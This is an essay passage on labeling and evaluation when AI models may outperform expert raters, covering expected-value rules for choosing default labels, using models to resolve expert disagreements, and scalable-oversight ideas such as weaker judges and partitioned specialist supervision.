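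The rule assumes that the expert is more accurate than the default label, which is no longer true everywhere. For example, GPT-6 Astra's answers led the physicists to correct their own solutions.

Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on a type of calculation and an expert 90%. If the model's label is the default, replacing it with the expert's loses 0.07 × $200 = $14 an item, even if the expert works for free. If the expert's label is the default, paying $3 to consult the model gains $14 − $3 = $11. The model is now the better-informed observer, and the expert is in the lay rater's earlier position.

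Disagreement among experts then no longer shows that the uncertainty is irreducible. If three physicists disagree about a calculation, the uncertainty may be aleatoric for physicists working alone but epistemic for those who can ask the model. The pilot would miss this because it measures only whether experts agree. After the experts have recorded their own labels, the evaluator should therefore run the strongest available model on the items they disagree about and show them its reasons.

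The experts still have to check those reasons. Jiang and colleagues had models resolve their disagreements for a weaker judge. They prove that consultation can be guaranteed to help only if at least one consultant is more capable than the judge. They also show that if the models nearly always end up agreeing and the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on, the judge's accuracy depends mainly on the models. An expert who approves whatever the models agree on would therefore also approve their shared mistakes.

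Experts may be able to partly check an output that none of them could verify alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using experts from different fields who can each rule out some answers without knowing the right one. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, each from a different specialty. A cardiologist who rules out the heart disease reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.58. If two more specialists rule out the diseases in their fields, only one diagnosis is left. If each specialist is right 95% of the time and they err independently, all three are right 86% of the time.

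A more capable model can help settle some kinds of disagreement more than others. It may find a fact that specialists missed, but paediatricians still decide what temperature their profession counts as a fever, and the user still decides whether a short answer is better than a long one.

Even for questions of fact, evaluators need evidence that the model is more accurate than the experts. Agreement with experts can't show this if the experts are making the mistakes, so the evidence has to come from a proof that people or computers can check, an experiment, or what later happens to the patient. When an answer is meant to make a suicidal user safer, evaluators often never learn the outcome, and without it they have no sound estimate of the model's or the expert's accuracy to use in the rule.
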